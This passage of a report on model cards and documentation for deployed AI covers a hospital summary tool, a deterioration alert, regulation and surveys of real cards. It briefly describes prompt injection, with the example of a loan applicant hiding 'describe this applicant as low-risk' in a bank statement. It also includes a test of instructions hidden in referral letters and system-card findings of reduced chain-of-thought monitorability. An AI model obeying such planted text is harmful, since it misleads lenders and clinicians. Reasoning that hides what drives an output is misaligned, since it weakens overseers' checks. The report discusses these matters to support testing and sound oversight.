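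A firm that measured a faithfulness rate of 80% on last year's model therefore knows little about this year's.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while processing text. This could in principle reveal influences that the written reasoning omits. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for years mainly to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months.

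Translating internal activity into text has worked better. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, and its researchers examine internal activity when they investigate unwanted behaviour. They don't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction in a similar way a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

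Internal evidence can therefore give a developer a reason to look into an output, and sometimes a clue about what caused it. It can't yet guarantee that a particular summary is right or fully explain it to the nurse. The translation into text is a post-hoc explanation, so somebody has to test its fidelity.

Most firms can't do this work themselves, because they send prompts to a model that runs on the developer's computers. A card that mentions internal monitoring should present it as one of the developer's safeguards, not as an explanation of outputs, and should state what the monitoring detects and how often it fails.

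### Better ways to check the text

The nurse doesn't always need to know how the model produced a statement. If the summary includes "beta blocker stopped on March 3" with a link to the note, she can check the statement by reading the note. It doesn't matter much whether the model used that note, as long as the note supports the statement.

The firm should measure whether each link leads to a real passage, whether the passage supports the statement, and how many statements have no link. It also has to check for later notes that make a statement out of date. If the summary links to a March 3 note that the drug was stopped, but a doctor restarted it on March 5, the summary is dangerously out of date even though the link is genuine. Links help the nurse check the statements in the summary, but they don't show whether anything was left out.

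A tool's output can also include a confidence level. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models could predict to a considerable degree whether they would answer a question correctly. But "95% sure" in a summary is also generated text, and the firm has to check its calibration as it would for a score. If only 340 of 400 statements marked "95% sure" are right, the screen should show 85%.

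Some models also supply a probability for each word. This is the probability of the wording, which can be quite different from the probability that the statement is true. For example, "metoprolol" and "a beta blocker" may both be correct, but the probability is split between them.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. If each of five answers had an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority would be right 99% of the time. But they come from the same model and the same record, so they often share a mistake. The firm might get these results from 1,000 questions about past patients:

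| Agreement among five answers | Questions | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 880 | 860 (98%) |
| Four | 70 | 49 (70%) |
| Three or fewer | 50 | 25 (50%) |

If nurses check the 120 questions where the answers differed, they will find 46 of the 66 errors. The other 20 errors are on questions where all five answers agreed. The model may, for instance, misread the same abbreviation every time. Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement shouldn't be shown on the screen as confirmation that the answer is correct.

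### What the system cards of autumn 2026 tell a deployer

Developers of leading models publish long system cards, but these concentrate on severe misuse and loss of control. The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, begins with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, followed by cyberattacks. These subjects matter to the public, but information about them doesn't help a hospital judge whether a generated summary has left out a drug.

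According to the card, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests, including tests for bias, on Mythos 5.1, while most customers get the more restricted Fable 5.1, so a firm must check which product a figure describes. Anthropic also warns that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests. The firm should find out whether any filter affects its own prompts and, as with a withheld score, show the nurse when a filter has blocked a summary.

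The card for the 5.2 models, released in November, has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Prompt injection is text in a document that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a loan applicant could hide the words "describe this applicant as low-risk" in a bank statement. A lender should therefore read that section and try the attack on its own system.

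The cards are most useful for what they report about written reasoning. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Davies and Bearman, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from previous models. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes monitoring as harder than for past models but still finds the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. From these three findings, a deployer can conclude that it shouldn't present a model's written reasoning to nurses or loan officers as the reason for an output.

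These warnings don't come with figures that a deployer could use to choose between models. In an audit of disclosures up to mid-October, Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI measured faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind did not report it systematically in its safety reports. Most of the results came from private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat.

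### NIST's profile for generative AI

In 2024, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. This companion to NIST's risk management framework covers generative AI and, like the framework, is voluntary. It lists two actions under MEASURE 2.9.

The first action, MS-2.9-001, is to apply explanation methods and document the results. Its examples, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, are more technical than most model cards, and a firm that can only send prompts can't use all of them:

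| Method | Use with the handover tool | Access the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompts | Change the patient's age and compare the summaries | Prompts and outputs |
| Occlusion or term reduction | Delete the note about the beta blocker and see whether the drug disappears from the summary | Prompts and outputs |
| Surrogate models | Train a simpler model to imitate one narrow decision, such as whether to mention a drug | Many prompts and outputs |
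| Gradient-based attributions | Calculate which words in the record affect the summary most | The model's internal workings |
| Analysis of embeddings | Examine how the model represents words and notes as numbers | The model's internal workings |

Written reasoning is not among the examples. The methods that need only prompts and outputs are also the easiest to explain to a hospital. "We deleted the note, and the drug disappeared from 97 of 100 summaries" is a clear result. For the other three summaries, the drug may have been mentioned elsewhere in the record, or the model may have inferred it from the patient's condition.

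The second action, MS-2.9-002, is to document details of the model, including its proposed use, its assumptions and limitations, where its data came from, and any fine-tuning or search over documents. The firm knows some of these details and the developer knows the rest. Under MEASURE 2.8, action MS-2.8-004 is to test with users whether the instructions for a system are adequate. For the handover tool, that could mean asking nurses what they would do when a statement has no link.

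### Article 53 and the Model Documentation Form

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It requires the developer to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The developer must also give firms that intend to build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act.

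The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement begins in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. A firm that picks an open model may be able to study its internal workings but receive less information from its developer.

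The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act and includes a Model Documentation Form. Each entry in the form is marked for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model. According to IBF Solutions' copy of the form, *Model Documentation Form*, developers should give firms their entries without waiting for a request. The authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

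Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum information that firms must receive. It covers the model's intended tasks, the systems it can be part of, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It has no item for error rates or explanations of outputs. A firm can argue that it can't have a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without test results, but the list itself doesn't entitle it to them.

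If the handover tool counts as high-risk, the firm will have to write instructions for use under Article 13. A completed Model Documentation Form will help the firm describe the model, but it won't include the tool's accuracy.

### What the firm has to test

The firm should test the finished tool, with the prompt, software and model version that the hospital will use. Its results might look like this:

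| Question | Test | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a summary wrong? | Nurses compare 300 summaries with the records | 36 contain a false statement; 24 omit something essential |
| Does the wording of a request matter? | Ask for each summary in five ways | An essential fact appears in some versions and not in others for 19 patients |
| Does the tool repeat other people's opinions? | Add a wrong diagnosis, attributed to a junior doctor, to 100 records | 31 summaries adopt it; 12 of these name the doctor's note as the source |
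| Do the links work? | Check every linked passage | 97% support the statement |
| Do long records cause omissions? | Compare short records with those over 100 pages | Essential facts missing from 4% and 19% |
| Can a document give the tool instructions? | Hide instructions in 100 referral letters | Two summaries follow them |
| Do nurses notice mistakes? | Give nurses summaries with known errors, with and without links | They find 40% without links and 65% with them |

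The third result belongs in the nurses' instructions as well as in the card, because nurses need to know that a diagnosis in the summary may be somebody else's opinion, even if it isn't labeled as one.

If none of the 300 summaries mixes up two patients, the true rate of mix-ups could still plausibly be as high as 1%. When a test finds no failures, a rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of cases to get the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate. At a rate of 1%, a hospital that produces 200 summaries a day would have about two mix-ups daily. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 summaries without a mix-up.

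The firm also has to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model, even if the prompt and the software stay the same. It should ask the developer to provide a fixed version and to give enough notice before withdrawing it for nurses to read another 300 records.

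## Checking a finished model card

A provider can run good tests and still publish a card that doesn't make clear to the nurse using the system what its output means. The first entry to check is the one that explains the output, because she acts on that output directly.

### Two entries for the same alert

A weak entry for the hospital alert might read: "Excellent predictive performance (AUC 0.93). Use with clinical judgement."

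Both sentences are easy to defend, but a nurse can't tell from the AUC how often an alert on her ward is right, and "clinical judgement" doesn't rule out any response to an alert. A nurse who called a doctor about every alert and one who ignored them all could both claim to have followed the instruction, so an auditor could never find a breach of it.

The full entry below is for the surgical ward and combines the provider's results with the hospital's. All the figures are invented.

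| Line | Entry | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Of 100 patients with a score of 0.50, about 16 die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | The nurse does not mistake 0.50 for an even chance |
| User and action | Ward nurses. After an alert, check the patient, then call a doctor. Call about any patient who worries you, whatever the score | The nurse knows her next step, and the auditor can compare it with what nurses did |
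| Threshold | 0.38, which treats a missed patient as nine times as bad as a false alarm | The auditor can question the ratio and check the setting |
| Results | In 5,000 past patients, the alert caught 66 of the 100 who deteriorated (95% interval 56% to 75%). Of 410 alerts, 66 were right (16%, interval 13% to 20%) | The nurse expects about five false alarms for each correct alert, and keeps checking patients without one |
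| Prevalence | 2% on this ward; 10% in the provider's test | A manager can see that the results may not apply to another ward |
| Explanation | The screen lists the three readings that raised the score most. They show what the model used, not what is wrong with the patient or which treatment would help | The nurse can spot a mistyped reading without treating the list as a diagnosis |
| Known failure | Patients on beta blockers: in the provider's test, at a threshold of 0.30, the alert caught only 21 of the 35 who deteriorated | The nurse does not find a low score reassuring for these patients |
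| When to disregard the score | A reading on the screen is wrong: correct it and assess the patient yourself. If no score appears, assess as usual | The nurse has a plan for the days when the system fails |
| Version and review | Model version 3.2; next check on March 1, 2027 | The auditor can tell whether the entry has expired |

The alert catches 66% of deteriorating patients on this ward, compared with 80% in the provider's card, because the hospital raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.38. Each figure is correct for its own threshold. If the hospital had copied the 80% into its entry, nurses might have relaxed the routine checks that catch the patients the alert misses. The beta blocker result also comes from the 0.30 threshold. At 0.38 the alert would catch at most 21 of those 35 patients, so the hospital should recount.

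### A reviewer's procedure

The reviewer should be someone who did not write the card but can see the live system's settings.

1. Trace each claim to its evidence. Mark every number and every word of praise, then ask for the test report, data or meeting record behind it. The 0.38 should lead to a record of who chose the ratio of nine to one. "Excellent" leads nowhere, so delete it.
2. Match the card to the system in use. Compare the model version, the threshold and the rule for missing readings with the live settings rather than with the vendor's brochure.
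3. Recompute one figure from the raw counts, preferably the one the nurse relies on most. Here, 66 divided by 410 is 16%.
4. Give the card to an intended user with three test cases, and see whether she reads the outputs correctly.
5. Record what is missing, who could supply it and by when. Note whether the provider never ran the test, ran it and withheld the result, or simply forgot to include it.

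Recomputing figures would catch errors even in published research on documentation. The main text of *What's documented in AI?* gives 32,111 out of 74,970 models as 44.2%, but the correct share, given in a caption, is 42.8%. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Their summary gives the number with no reported sample size as 385, or 53.3%, but the body of the paper gives 368, which matches the percentage. These errors don't affect the papers' conclusions, but a similar error in an alert's threshold could affect patients.

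For the fourth step, the reviewer might use these cases:

| Case | What a nurse who has understood the entry does |
|---|---|
| The score is 0.50 and all readings are current | Checks the patient and calls a doctor; puts the risk at about 16%, not 50% |
| The score is 0.12, but the patient takes a beta blocker and seems confused | Calls a doctor anyway |
| The score is 0.61 and the screen shows 31 breaths a minute, but she counts 13 | Corrects the reading and assesses the patient herself |

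One wrong answer is reason enough to look at the wording again. Three right answers from one nurse are only weak evidence that the wording is clear. If one nurse in five would misread an entry, a test with a single nurse has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With ten nurses, the chance falls to about 11%.

The nurse also has to find the right line. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, asked 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers where they would look for answers to questions about a medical AI device. They chose from simplified titles for the 12 items that the EU AI Act requires in instructions for use. For human oversight, 71% picked the same section. Only 44% agreed on where to find which patients the device does not suit, and 19% on where to find which characteristics of a case it takes into account. The study did not test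 whether people understood the text under the titles. A reviewer can use the same method by showing a nurse only the card's headings and asking where she would look to find out which patients the alert handles badly.

### What surveys of real cards have measured

The largest survey of model cards covers Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *What's documented in AI?* reports how many cards contained each section:

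| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Software found these sections by searching for keywords, so it counted a section whether or not its contents were true. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appear to be standard text that model-building tools inserted automatically.

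Later surveys are smaller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics but only about 20% covered interpretability. The earlier figure for metrics was 15.4%, but the sample and criteria were different, so it's hard to know how much of the increase is real. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse and found some in 12. Its main analysis counted features such as a card's length and links, and the paper acknowledges that these counts cannot distinguish a long card from one that explains limitations.

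Researchers disagree about whether popular models have better cards. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that completeness rises with popularity, while *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found no significant difference between more and less popular models on Hugging Face. The 2022 paper also judged that model documentation is often vague, which counting sections can't detect.

The best-known measure of transparency for the companies behind the largest models is an annual index of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters to anyone reading a card's results because a model can do well on questions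 that were in its training data.

Some of the fall comes from the method, because the team changed the indicators, set a higher bar for several, and gathered the information itself for six companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the fall was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The December 2025 edition is still the newest on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding of a decline and adds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track explainability over time.

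### Public summaries of medical devices

Public summaries of AI medical devices also often omit important information, even though a regulator reviews the devices before sale. Lin and colleagues read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Sensitivity appeared in 24.0% of them, positive predictive value in 6.2% and the demographic make-up of the test population in 4.5%. Summaries from 2021 onwards included assessments of demographic bias more often than earlier ones (19.3% against 2.5%), but included the results of safety assessments less often (13.4% against 36.8%).

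These figures somewhat overstate the problem. The 691 devices include PET/CT scanners that use AI to process images, and sensitivity may not be meaningful for those. A manufacturer may also have given the FDA results that the public summary omits. Still, newer devices do not look much better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity.

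*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but gave the locations of the training data for only five.

A well-written model card can't make up for missing evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counted devices authorised up to December 5, 2025. A card for one of the other 1,354 devices that stated "no evidence that patients do better" would be a good card for a product with a serious gap. Conversely, Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, offer a hypothesis for others to test: a summary may be full of technical detail but give outsiders few ways to assess the device.

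### Do cards change what people decide?

*What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29% (interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the other 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as in their comparison group. The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But the researchers added the smaller batch's cards just one week later, so its follow-up period also included Thanksgiving. A rise in downloads also doesn't show that people chose the right model.

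Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, came closer to testing a decision. They asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write emails for or against two hypothetical supermarket systems, a face-recognition checkout and a licence plate reader. Each person used a short card for one system and a full report for the other. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

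| Writers | Average rating with the report | With the card | Average time with the report | With the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

This is good evidence that short documents help people write specific, well-argued recommendations. The task had no right answer, so the study could not test whether the recommendations were right. Everyone also had some document to work from, so there was no comparison between having a card and having nothing.

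A label can also change people's decisions without improving them. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports survey experiments in which patients considered labels for an AI device in cardiology. Their trust and willingness to use it rose most with information about oversight by their care provider, regulatory approval, high performance and the AI's added value. They cared less about whether the validation was external or internal, although that difference mattered a great deal for Epic's first sepsis model.

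In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts three documents about the same model: a model card, a checklist for academic papers, and "Model Facts", a format that borrows from the fact boxes for drugs. The participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, although they found that it lacked details of the training data. Clinicians found the AUC hard to apply and wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. The experts complained that developers fill in the warnings too vaguely. The ranking is tentative because there were only 16 participants and they all saw the documents in the same order, but the complaints apply exactly to the weak entry for the hospital alert.

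### Unread, self-serving and out of date

The simplest objection to model cards is that busy people don't read them. An interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people turn to documentation only when they run into trouble, and the Dutch clinicians expected colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers. A statement of intended use can't prevent misuse if nobody reads it. Mingels and colleagues describe the misuse of INFLUENCE, a breast cancer tool that its developers designed for patients who had finished curative treatment. Others used it for decisions about the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

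The usual reply is to publish the card in layers. The nurse's screen would show what the score means, what to do about it and when to disregard it, with a link to the rest. The auditor would start with the threshold, the intervals and the evidence. Spagnolli and colleagues' results support this, because readers' priorities differed. Among 24 questions about a device, health professionals ranked the one about training 7th and managers ranked it 21st. However, Bogucka and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts found a short card easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less.

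Some AI experts in the Dutch study wanted the software to go further and block uses outside the model's scope. Clinicians were divided. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds are fitter than some patients in their sixties, and thought the doctor should decide. Blocking is easier to justify when a reading is missing.

The criticism that cards are self-serving is harder to answer, because providers write them about their own products. *What's documented in AI?* notes that cards don't go through anything like peer review, and finds that limitations sections were becoming less common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent use.

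Only outside checks can close that gap, and they are done inconsistently. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate a model before release. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a finding that only 44% of hospitals had assessed bias locally. Even a self-serving card is useful if it commits the provider to figures that others can test. The Michigan team could show how far Epic's first sepsis model fell short partly because Epic had stated an AUC in writing.

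Cards also go out of date. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that providers keep documentation in step with the latest version of the model, show when they last updated it, and provide a machine-readable copy alongside the one for people. A hospital could then have software compare the card's version number and threshold with the live settings every night and send a warning if they differ. This would automate the second step of the review but not the first, because the software could confirm that the threshold is 0.38 but not that the alert caught 66 of 100 patients.

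*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that manufacturers do not give clinicians enough relevant information and that model cards are not yet widely used.

### Cards drafted by AI

Another interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* thought cards are uninformative because they are hard to make. In 2026, several papers explored having AI write them, including *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, *MetaGAI* and *AdaQE-CG*.

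Such drafts are hard to score well. *AdaQE-CG* uses a completeness index that gives every field the same weight. A card therefore loses as many points for leaving out the licence as for leaving out the limitations, though missing limitations might badly mislead the nurse, who would hardly notice a missing licence. *MetaGAI*, a benchmark for AI-drafted cards, points out that existing cards often have missing or incomplete sections on evaluation and limitations. An AI trained on those cards could learn to leave out the same things.

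AI can help collect the material. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents meaningfully improved their search for companies' disclosures, but people still reviewed every item the agents retrieved. AI drafting seems safest for facts that are recorded automatically, as in the automatic sections on environmental impact. Tools can track a model's emissions during training, so nobody has to remember or judge them. An AI could similarly copy the alert's version, threshold and test counts from the provider's records.

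If an AI drafts the model card and nobody has written down that the hospital behind the test data has no maternity ward, the AI might fill the gap with a plausible sentence about "diverse adult patients". The provider should therefore instruct the AI to link every claim to a source file and to write "no evidence found" where there is none. The reviewer should then open every link, because an AI-drafted card may contain sentences that no person has checked.
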